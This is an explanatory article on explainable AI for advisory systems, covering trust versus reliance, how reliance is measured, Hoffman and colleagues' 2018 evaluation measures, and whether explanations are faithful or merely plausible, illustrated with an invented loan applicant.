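# Do explanations make people rely on AI advice, and do they improve decisions?

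## What do trust, reliance and explanation mean when an AI gives advice?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that give people an account of why an AI system produced an output. Many XAI studies concern systems that only advise. A model recommends a diagnosis, a price or a lending decision, and a person decides whether to follow it. Designers add explanations in the hope that people will accept good advice and reject bad advice, and researchers have run many experiments to test whether they do. To interpret these experiments, readers need to distinguish between trusting a system, doing what it recommends, and being right to do so, which people conflate in ordinary speech.

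### One loan application, several explanations

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each accepted or rejected eight loan requests in the main session. One group saw only the applicant's details. A second group also saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation, and its accuracy on test cases (83%). The other four groups saw all of that plus an explanation, and each group got a different type.

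The types are easier to compare using one invented loan applicant. She has a good income, but she missed payments on an earlier loan and started her present job only a few months ago. The AI gives her 40 points, and acceptance requires 60, so it recommends rejection to the loan officer, who makes the decision.

A feature attribution shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Here the missed payments took 15 points off the applicant's score and the short time in the job took off 10, while her income added 10. Cau and Spano calculated these contributions with SHAP, a common method that uses an idea from game theory to divide a result among the inputs. They drew each contribution as a bar, purple if it counted towards rejection and green if it counted towards acceptance, with longer bars for larger contributions.

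An explanation by similar examples would instead show a few comparable applicants. Cau and Spano took the three people in the AI's training data whose details were closest to the applicant's, showed the AI's prediction for each, and highlighted the values that differed. They suspected that some users would simply follow the majority of the three predictions. Another group saw an if-then rule, along the lines of "if there are missed payments and the job is less than a year old, reject". They also saw the rule's precision (how reliably it predicts the AI's output) and its coverage (how many cases it applies to).

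A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. The AI would have recommended that the officer accept this applicant if she had no missed payments and had been in her job longer. She needs both changes because she is 20 points short and a clean record would recover only 15. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them are changed, but not when only some are. The paper also describes a weakness of feature weights: a heavily weighted feature may have no effect on the decision. For example, the applicant's income earned her 10 points, but the AI would have recommended rejection with or without them.

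Another type of explanation is the written rationale, which language models have made easy to produce. For the loan, it might read: "The missed payments and the short time in the job outweigh the good income." In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested such rationales with 240 participants, who used photographs and specifications to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 supplied the advice and, for half the participants, a reason of at most two sentences. Some language models also produce a reasoning trace, which is text written before the answer and shown to users in full or as a summary. A rationale or a trace may be a faithful explanation, which correctly describes what produced the output, or only a justification, which argues that the output is right.

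All these examples concern a single case, and researchers call them local explanations. A global explanation describes how the model works as a whole.

### Why people ask for explanations

The most accurate machine-learning models are often black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how the inputs turn into an output, yet a person is still responsible for the outcome. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) traces the rise of explainable AI (XAI) partly to this tension, and notes that transparency and accountability often require explanations. Another hope is that explanations will improve decisions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes the intuition that someone who sees a faulty explanation will look harder at the recommendation behind it.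 Over many cases, explanations might also improve a user's mental model, which is their understanding of how the AI works and where it fails. Hoffman and colleagues proposed a framework for measuring such effects in 2018. The two reasons for giving explanations, accountability and better decisions, need separate evidence, because an explanation could satisfy an auditor without changing any of a loan officer's decisions.

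### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice in a decision. Definitions of trust differ in wording more than in substance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from older research on automation, where trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it more briefly as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party.

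Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option available. A customer may also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation because they think it is mistaken. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a loan officer with sixty files left at four in the afternoon may follow an AI that they do not trust.

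In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and their intentions towards the AI followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was moderate (r = .425), so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. Participants who used the explanations more also tended to score higher on the questionnaire, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to score lower. If a study finds that explanations raise trust scores, that is therefore only weak evidence that they increase reliance, and it leaves open whether more reliance would be good. Many papers nevertheless treat "trust" and "reliance" as interchangeable, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, and some even call reliance a behavioural measure of trust.

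### When reliance is appropriate

Suppose the applicant would repay the loan, so the AI's recommendation to reject her is wrong. An officer who follows it shows overreliance, which means following wrong advice. If the applicant would default, the recommendation is correct, and an officer who grants the loan anyway shows underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues draw these distinctions case by case.

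The overall share of advice a person follows is a poor measure of how well they decide. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and a person who follows seven of the ten. If the person follows the seven right ones, all ten final decisions are correct. If they follow the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four decisions are correct. Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest a looser usage, in which overreliance means following the AI more often than it is right and underreliance means following it less often than it is right. By that definition, the person in the second scenario neither overrelies nor underrelies, yet six of their ten decisions are wrong, so the case-by-case meaning is more useful.

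Complementary performance is a more demanding standard. A person and an AI achieve it when they decide more accurately together than either does alone. (Schoeffer and colleagues compare the pair only with the AI, which is an easier standard to meet when the person is more accurate than the AI.) Accepting all of the AI's advice cannot achieve it, because the pair is then only as accurate as the AI. Complementary performance is also not always possible. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could learn to spot, from random errors, which have none. If all of an AI's errors are random, the best policy is always to follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person, and never to follow it if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors are recognisable, and an explanation can help only if it makes them easier to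 recognise.

### How experiments measure reliance

Most experiments use one of two designs. In the concurrent design, participants see the case and the AI's advice together and give one answer. In the sequential design, they answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again. Psychologists who study human advice call the sequential design a judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 20 used the sequential design and four used the concurrent design; some used both.

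*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) shows how a sequential trial runs. Participants read a profile of a person, chose between two predictions about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language. To check whether they had read the explanation, the trial required them to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. They then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

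Researchers record the person's first answer, so they can see what the advice changed. If the person and the AI disagree on a two-option choice, one of them must be right, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Underreliance |
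| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Overreliance |

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates from these outcomes: how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to right advice, and how often people who started with a right answer keep it despite wrong advice. Both rates exclude cases where the first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers cannot infer reliance from such agreement.

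The concurrent design cannot separate the AI's influence from agreement that would have happened anyway. Suppose a participant never looks at the AI and is right 65% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. In a two-option choice, this person will match right advice 65% of the time and wrong advice 35% of the time, and a researcher will record those matches as "following" even though the advice had no influence. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that in the sequential design people may cling to their first answer, and that in many real workplaces nobody records an independent judgement before the AI's recommendation appears. A loan officer who opens a file and finds the recommendation at the top, for example, is in the concurrent situation.

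With either design, a test of explanations needs a comparison group that receives the AI's recommendation without an explanation. If the comparison group gets no AI advice at all, any improvement in the group given explanations may come from the recommendation alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision, so that the effect of each can be seen separately.

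### How reliance turns into accuracy

For a choice between two options, three numbers determine how accurate the final decisions are. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r1* the rate at which people follow right advice, and *r0* the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Then:

Accuracy = *a* · *r1* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r0*)

The first term is the share of decisions in which the AI is right and the person follows its advice, and the second is the share in which the AI is wrong and the person overrides it. Overriding wrong advice always produces the right answer when there are only two options, but with three or more, the person could choose another wrong answer.

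Suppose an explanation makes people more willing to follow an AI that is right 80% of the time. It raises the share of right advice they follow (*r1*) from 75% to 85%, and the share of wrong advice they follow (*r0*) from 50% to 65%. In 100 decisions, people now follow 68 of the 80 pieces of right advice instead of 60, and override 7 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice instead of 10. They gain eight correct decisions and lose three, so accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. The result would be different with a less accurate AI.

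| AI's accuracy | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| 60% | 65% | 65% | none |
| 50% | 62.5% | 60% | −2.5 points |

The break-even point is *a* = 60%, where the gain on right advice, 10 points times *a*, equals the loss on wrong advice, 15 points times (1 − *a*). In general, the break-even value of *a* is the rise in *r0* divided by the sum of the two rises.

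The explanation does not make users in this example better at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice shrinks from 25 percentage points to 20. Signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes, gives much the same result, with a sensitivity score of 0.67 before the explanation and 0.65 after. The explanation has only made people readier to accept advice, which improves their accuracy when the AI is usually right. Even in the favourable case, the person and the AI together do not achieve complementary performance, since the AI alone would have scored 80%.

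Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if people cannot tell right advice from wrong, so that *r1* and *r0* are equal, their accuracy still rises steadily with the share of advice they follow, as long as the AI is better than chance. If the AI is right 70% of the time, following 90% of its advice instead of half raises these people's expected accuracy from 50% to 66%.

They also show that accuracy can mislead when a study reports nothing else. They imagine people who follow half of this AI's advice at random and score 50%, then two explanations that each raise accuracy to 60%. With the first explanation, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, including everything the AI gets wrong, and the 10% they override is all correct. A bank that cares about catching the AI's mistakes would want the first explanation, but couldn't identify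 it from accuracy alone.

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the AI was right in exactly 75% of them. Written explanations raised the rate of following right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate of overriding wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. With these figures, the formula gives an accuracy of about 62% without explanations and 65% with them. The effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and Mishra and colleagues do not attribute the gain to better judgement.

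Their other intervention is closer to the invented case. Some participants saw the AI's overall verdict along with one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications. They followed right advice 74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%, and overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%. Accuracy rose by about two points, but the gain was not statistically significant. By the formula, the break-even accuracy for these changes is about 55%, so they would have made decisions slightly worse with an AI that was right half the time.

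Across all groups, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of their decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their overall accuracy was about 64%, compared with the 75% they could have expected by accepting every recommendation.

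## What did Hoffman and colleagues propose in 2018?

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed ways to measure whether an AI's explanations work. A company that builds an explanation tool for loan officers, for example, could measure whether the officers like the explanations, understand the AI better, trust it with good reason, and make fewer mistakes. The paper also proposed a theory of how each of these leads to the next.

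Hoffman and colleagues wrote the paper for the explainable AI programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The programme concentrated on deep networks and other machine-learning systems. Hoffman's team gathered existing knowledge about explanation from psychology and related fields. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the same programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) urged AI researchers to report experiments as psychologists do, with details of the participants, procedure and control conditions. They also wanted researchers to evaluate the person and the machine working together, not only each on its own.

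### A chain of hypotheses

Hoffman and colleagues propose that initial instruction gives a new user a rough mental model of the task and the AI, which experience, including explanations, then refines. They hypothesise that good and satisfying explanations help users build a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance.

Suppose a loan officer reads a few dozen feature attributions and finds them clear. The officer notices that the AI takes off points whenever an applicant has recently changed jobs, even if they moved from one secure job to a better one. From then on, the officer double-checks the AI's rejections of such applicants, accepts most of its other advice, and makes fewer mistakes.

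Any step in the chain can fail. An officer may find the explanations clear but still misunderstand the AI, or may understand it well but have no time to act on that knowledge. Hoffman and colleagues present the chain as a hypothesis and did not test experimentally whether explanations raise trust or reliance. They collected data only on one of their questionnaires. Other researchers have since tested whether explanations change what people do and how accurate their decisions are.

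### Good explanations and satisfied users

Hoffman and colleagues argue that whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and wants to do. A user who asks "How does it work?" needs a different answer from one who asks "What do I do if it gets it wrong?"

Hoffman and colleagues separate the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers who did not build the system should judge goodness, looking at the explanation outside any particular use. They answer yes or no to seven statements, for example that the explanation is sufficiently detailed. Users judge satisfaction after working with the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the AI.

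The satisfaction scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The statements cover mostly the same qualities as the goodness checklist, including detail, completeness, accuracy, and whether the explanation helps the user judge when to trust the tool. Most concern how the tool works in general, so they suit global explanations better than local ones. An officer who has learnt that missed payments lowered one applicant's score by 15 points may not know whether to agree that this explains "how the tool works".

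### What users understand and what they want to know

Hoffman and colleagues note that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. They list eleven methods for finding out what a user's mental model contains. In a prediction task, the loan officer would see a new application, predict the AI's recommendation, state their confidence and explain the prediction. In a glitch-detector task, users look for errors that researchers have planted in an explanation. In ShadowBox Lite, users list what is right and wrong with a proposed explanation and then compare their list with an expert's.

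Researchers can score the answers by breaking them into concepts, relations and propositions. For example, Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions in an expert's short explanation of how a car's cruise control works. The share of these that a user also mentions is a rough measure of how complete the user's mental model is.

They advise researchers to use more than one method, because different methods can give conflicting results. In one older study they cite, users who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even wrong understanding of it. That result fits poorly with the proposed chain, since these people performed well without a good mental model.

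Studying mental models takes a lot of work, so Hoffman and colleagues suggest doing it with only 10 to 12 participants. If the participants with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance alone. This shortcut is risky, because with ten people even a correlation of .6 could be due to chance.

Hoffman and colleagues also propose measuring curiosity, since people often look for an explanation when they notice a gap in their knowledge. Whenever users ask for an explanation, they can tick their reasons on a six-item checklist, such as that the AI's action surprised them or that they want to know why it did not decide differently. Designers can learn from the answers which parts of the system need explaining. Hoffman and colleagues warn that explanations can also suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model, for instance by overwhelming users with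 detail or leaving them no way to ask questions.

### Trust that keeps changing

Hoffman and colleagues think people always have some mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust towards a computer system. A loan officer might rightly trust an AI's advice on salaried applicants and wrongly trust its advice on self-employed ones. Unjustified trust makes overreliance more likely, and unjustified mistrust makes underreliance more likely.

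Hoffman and colleagues describe trust as continuing exploration that should never settle at a fixed level. In their example, a sceptical user receives a good explanation and comes to trust the AI with good reason. Then the AI makes a classification mistake no human would make, and the user starts to doubt all its classifications, including the many that are right. Further explanations and more experience can restore appropriate trust.

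Users also need to recognise when they should not trust an AI even though it is working as it should. Suppose the largest employer in town closed last week. The AI may score an applicant who worked there as its designers intended, but the officer knows about the closure, which is not in the file.

If trust changes in this way, measuring it only once, at the end of an experiment, misses most of the changes. Two officers may give the same final rating even though one grew steadily more confident and the other lost all trust halfway through and then began to regain it. Hoffman and colleagues found that existing trust scales treated trust as a fixed state. They recommended asking a few questions after individual recommendations or explanations, and giving the full questionnaire partway through and again at the end.

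Their own trust questionnaire has eight statements, most adapted from a scale for drivers learning to use cruise control. A higher total means more trust, whether or not that trust is justified. One statement includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time." A user who strongly agrees with this about an AI that is right 80% of the time gets the top score for that statement, even though the belief is wrong. To find out whether trust is justified, researchers have to compare the answers with the AI's actual record.

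### Measuring performance

Hoffman and colleagues propose measuring how well the person and the AI do the main task, how well the user predicts the AI's outputs, and how easily the user can correct the AI. They suggest comparing the results with current practice, or with the same system with its explanations disabled or weakened. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanations.

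Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that the "most powerful and direct" evaluation may be to see how readily prospective users adopt the system. But they acknowledge that shallow explanations may be enough to persuade many users. Adoption therefore shows what users want, which may have little to do with how good their decisions are.

Despite its title, the paper offers measures but no metrics, which Hoffman and colleagues prefer to define as thresholds for deciding whether a result is good enough. In their example, a success rate below 90% could mean trouble for a surgeon who specialises in carpal tunnel syndrome, while a spinal surgeon with a 90% rate would seem extraordinarily good. They think such thresholds have to come from policy. An average satisfaction score of 4 out of 5 therefore doesn't show by itself whether a result is good enough.

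### How well did they test the satisfaction scale?

Hoffman and colleagues report their own tests for only one of these instruments, the satisfaction scale. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people, many of them computer scientists, rated each of nine candidate statements as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Many participants found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the team dropped it.

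The team converted the answers to a score between −1 and +1, where a score above zero means that more than half of the raters considered a statement essential or useful. The average score was 0.60 for computer scientists, 0.57 for a group labelled "others", and 0.43 for both people with doctorates and self-described researchers. Hoffman and colleagues took these results as reasonably high agreement, although two of the four averages were below the 0.50 they cite as the minimum. The 35 raters were judging whether the statements belonged in a questionnaire, not rating explanations.

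Hoffman and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which is high. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to the different items on a scale go together, not whether the items measure what they are supposed to. The reported alpha is also inconsistent with the average correlation they give between items, 0.71, because eight items that correlated so strongly would normally produce an alpha of about 0.95. They do not specify whose answers the alpha comes from, and the only ratings they have described by that point are those from the DARPA meeting.

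For the other test, eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and directions on mobile phones. Experts wrote the good explanations, and the research team wrote sparse, bad ones with irrelevant details and some errors. The good explanation of hurricane forecasts describes a model that divides the atmosphere into small regions and calculates how air moves between them. In the bad one, the computer looks up the paths of earlier hurricanes that started in the same place. This is false, but it might satisfy a reader who knows nothing about forecasting.

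Good explanations received an average score of 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large difference of about one and a half times the typical spread of the scores. The paper reports the test result as F(1,6) = .455 with p below .08. F compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, and an F of .455 would give a p of about .53, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about half the time. The printed averages and spreads, with four people in each group, give an F of 4.55 and a p of about .077, so the decimal point in the reported F is almost certainly misplaced.

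Even the corrected result is not significant at the usual .05 level. The average of 42.75 is also impossible on the printed scale, since eight items worth up to five points each have a maximum total of 40. It would be possible with the original nine items, but Hoffman and colleagues write that the test used the scale that remained after the ratings at the DARPA meeting. They conclude that the scale is valid, but eight volunteers are too few to show that.

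### What changed in 2023

The team published a revised version in a journal as *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). It leaves out the alpha, the averages and the significance test, so it does not correct the F value. It also shortens the satisfaction scale to seven statements, dropping the one closest to appropriate reliance, which was about judging when to trust the tool and when not to.

The revision is more cautious in other ways. The team describe their own tests as small-scale and call for proper validation. They still use the diagram of the causal chain to show what researchers should measure, but call it "deficient" as a psychological model. They add that people rarely make sense of an AI in a fixed series of stages, and may feel satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

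*Measures for explainable AI* also reports that some of DARPA's research teams adopted some of the measures in the programme's later years. Research with the measures suggested that people need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model of an AI and begin to trust it. If so, a questionnaire at the end of a long experiment would miss the period when trust forms. Hoffman and colleagues still favour repeated measurement, but note that frequent questionnaires burden participants.

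Neither version reports a test of the trust questionnaire. In 2018 the team argued that it must be reliable because its items resemble those of older questionnaires, especially one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested that older questionnaire with 1,485 people, who watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The questionnaire's designers had intended it to measure a single attitude, but two attitudes, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better.

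This matters for the 2018 questionnaire because it combines a borrowed statement, "I am wary of the [tool]", with seven positive ones. A loan officer might be confident that the AI is usually right and also wary of what it does to unusual applicants. A single total would give this officer a middling score that describes neither attitude. Scharowski and Brühlmann did not test the 2018 questionnaire itself, but their result undermines the argument that it is good because it draws on the older one.

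### Do people's ratings predict what they do?

Researchers still use questionnaires widely, usually alongside measures of behaviour. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies collected self-reports, most often of participants' confidence in their decisions. The reviewers conclude that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately, partly since people may report high trust in an AI simply because it agrees with them, even when both are wrong. They included only studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, so their review cannot show how many other studies use only questionnaires. They also found little research on how reliance develops over time, even though Hoffman and colleagues had called in 2018 for researchers to measure trust repeatedly.

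A fact-checking experiment shows how far ratings and behaviour can diverge. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could open. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read the reasons for the verdict, another read the reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a comparison group saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

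| Group | Helpfulness of explanations (1–5) | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement only | 3.32 | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 3.88 | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 3.80 | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Participants rated both kinds of written explanation as more helpful than the restatement. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they used the AI's verdicts or how much they trusted the AI. A company that looked only at the helpfulness ratings would have concluded that the explanations worked. However, Warren and colleagues suspect that access to the evidence documents made up for the missing explanations in the comparison group, so the groups might have differed without those documents.

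Participants' reports about the evidence also differed from their behavior. In the comparison group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that read explanations. Yet all three groups named the evidence as a basis for their decisions about equally often, in 65% to 71% of decisions. People can open a document without basing a decision on it, but the self-reports alone would not have shown that people with explanations checked less.

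This experiment also produced the correlation of .425 between trust scores and following the AI's advice, which the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints. Both texts give the correlation within each of the three groups, and all three are negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Correlations that are negative within every group can be positive overall only if the groups differ a lot in both trust and behaviour. These groups hardly differed in either, so at least some of the numbers must be wrong. The three negative values average −.29, which is exactly the overall correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and using the evidence. They may therefore have printed the group figures for the wrong variable, in which case .425 would stand.

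Even then, the correlation would not show that trust leads people to follow advice. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after making all their decisions, so those who had often used the AI's verdicts may have reported more trust because they had used them. The questionnaire covers people's intentions towards the AI as well as their beliefs about it, and the thesis reinterprets it as a measure of "subjective reliance". On that reading, the study found only a moderate correlation between people's stated willingness to rely on the AI and how much they had just relied on it.

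## Does an explanation show how the AI decided, or only argue for its answer?

A loan officer who finds an explanation clear and convincing still does not know whether it correctly describes how the AI decided. The earlier applicant scored 40 points, 20 short of acceptance, partly because her missed payments lowered her score by 15. A feature attribution is faithful if it lists such contributions correctly.

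The same recommendation could instead come with this text: "The applicant has few savings, and borrowers without savings often default when something goes wrong." This AI does not use savings, so the text is only a justification, even though it may well be true and gives a sensible reason to turn her down.

The difference matters when the officer learns something new. Suppose the applicant brings a letter from her old bank saying it recorded the missed payments by mistake. An officer who has the faithful explanation can add back 15 points and see that the applicant's score should be 55, five short of acceptance. An officer who has only the justification would have no reason to think the letter affects the recommendation. An auditor looking for discrimination would have a similar problem, because the text about savings would read the same even if the AI had taken off points for the applicant's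 neighbourhood.

### Where the distinction comes from

Early medical AI programs could show accurately how they reached their advice, but could not justify the rules behind it. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, applied if-then rules written with experts and explained its advice by printing the rules it had used. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a rule that an infected patient living in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. The program contained no information about why living there should matter, so its explanation could not give doctors the reason.

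William Clancey and William Swartout both analysed this limitation in their 1979 dissertations. Swartout's later program XPLAIN was one of the first to separate explanation from justification, and used background medical knowledge to justify its recommendations. He and Johanna Moore later criticised the "recap as explanation myth", the belief that replaying a program's steps is enough to explain its answer. Doctors ignored advice that came without a rationale. In a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for diagnostic systems, explaining decisions to doctors came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

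Some developers then built a second program to explain the first one's conclusions. Wick and Thompson's REX (1992) reconstructed an argument for the main program's conclusion that was easier to follow than the steps the program had taken. But when one program decides and another explains, the explanation may not match how the decision was made. Mueller and colleagues warn that a justification can deceive. Telling doctors that the country's best physicians supplied a system's knowledge may persuade them to adopt it without teaching them anything about its limitations.

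In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney drew a related distinction for recommender systems, between explanations that inform users about an item and explanations that promote it. Mueller and colleagues cite that work for the finding that explanations can persuade users to accept recommendations without leaving them satisfied with their decisions, which sales figures alone would not show.

Most researchers now use the terms faithfulness and plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will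 act on it with confidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If they are right, human ratings measure plausibility, including ratings from the goodness checklist and satisfaction scale that Hoffman and colleagues proposed. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not the model is correct.

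### How an explanation method can misdescribe the model

Many XAI methods are post hoc, meaning they explain a finished model, often without looking inside it. One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the AI's behaviour on similar cases. To explain a loan decision, LIME would generate many slightly altered copies of the application, run the AI on each, and find a weighted sum of a few features that roughly reproduces the AI's outputs. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling adds its own uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

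The simple model may also be unable to represent the AI's rule. Suppose another bank's AI starts an applicant at 65 points and takes off 25 only if she has both missed payments and a short time in her job. She has both, so she scores 40, below the 60 she needs. A weighted sum cannot express "only if both". Fitted equally to the four possible combinations of having or not having each problem, it subtracts 12.5 points for each one. An officer who learns that the missed payments were recorded by mistake would expect her score to rise to 52.5, which is still a rejection. The AI would give her 65 and recommend acceptance. LIME gives more weight to the copies closest to the real case, which would reduce this error but not remove it.

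Researchers often check such methods by measuring fidelity, the share of cases where the simple model gives the same output as the AI. But Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong feature. In their proof, two features always have the same value, and the AI uses one while the explanation uses the other. For example, suppose all members of one ethnic group in a town live in the same district, and nobody else lives there. If an AI rejects members of the group, a rule that rejects residents of the district would agree with it in every case, so the rule would have 100% fidelity without mentioning ethnicity.

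### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black boxes and build models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she reasons that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model completely could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when.

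Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and that it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She does not show that COMPAS ignores race, which is hard for outsiders to establish because the program is proprietary. But her example supports the same conclusion as the proof about correlated features, since a model that predicts COMPAS's scores well may still be wrong about what COMPAS uses.

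Explanations can also leave out too much. Saliency maps show which parts of an image an AI used, but not how it used them. In an example from Rudin, the map of an AI's evidence that a picture contains a Siberian husky looks almost identical to the map of its evidence that the same picture contains a flute.

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, interpretable models need not be less accurate. When data come as a table of meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to interpret the results and correct the data improved it much more. She also reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130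 inputs. A judge can see that the three rules leave out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting that a method is "inherently interpretable" without testing it. Researchers used to regard attention, a mechanism that weights words in a language model, as interpretable by design, until later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, but they consider perfection too strict a standard and would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks or kinds of input. A method whose explanations are wrong 10% of the time is much more useful if people know which cases to distrust.

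Lakkaraju and Bastani also think complex models typically perform better and are therefore preferable in many situations. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from data in tables, where her argument is strong. A bank that scores loans on a few dozen features should at least try a readable model first. But nobody has a readable substitute for a language model that can draft a contract or debug software.

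Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong also depends on her definition of an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. A counterfactual explanation is only a claim that certain changes to the application would have changed the recommendation. That claim can be exactly right without imitating the rest of the model, and anyone with access to the AI can test it by running the AI on the changed application.

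### Reasons that language models write

A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer, but the way it generates text doesn't guarantee that the reason matches what produced the answer. Researchers test for mismatches by introducing an influence they control and checking whether the model's text mentions it.

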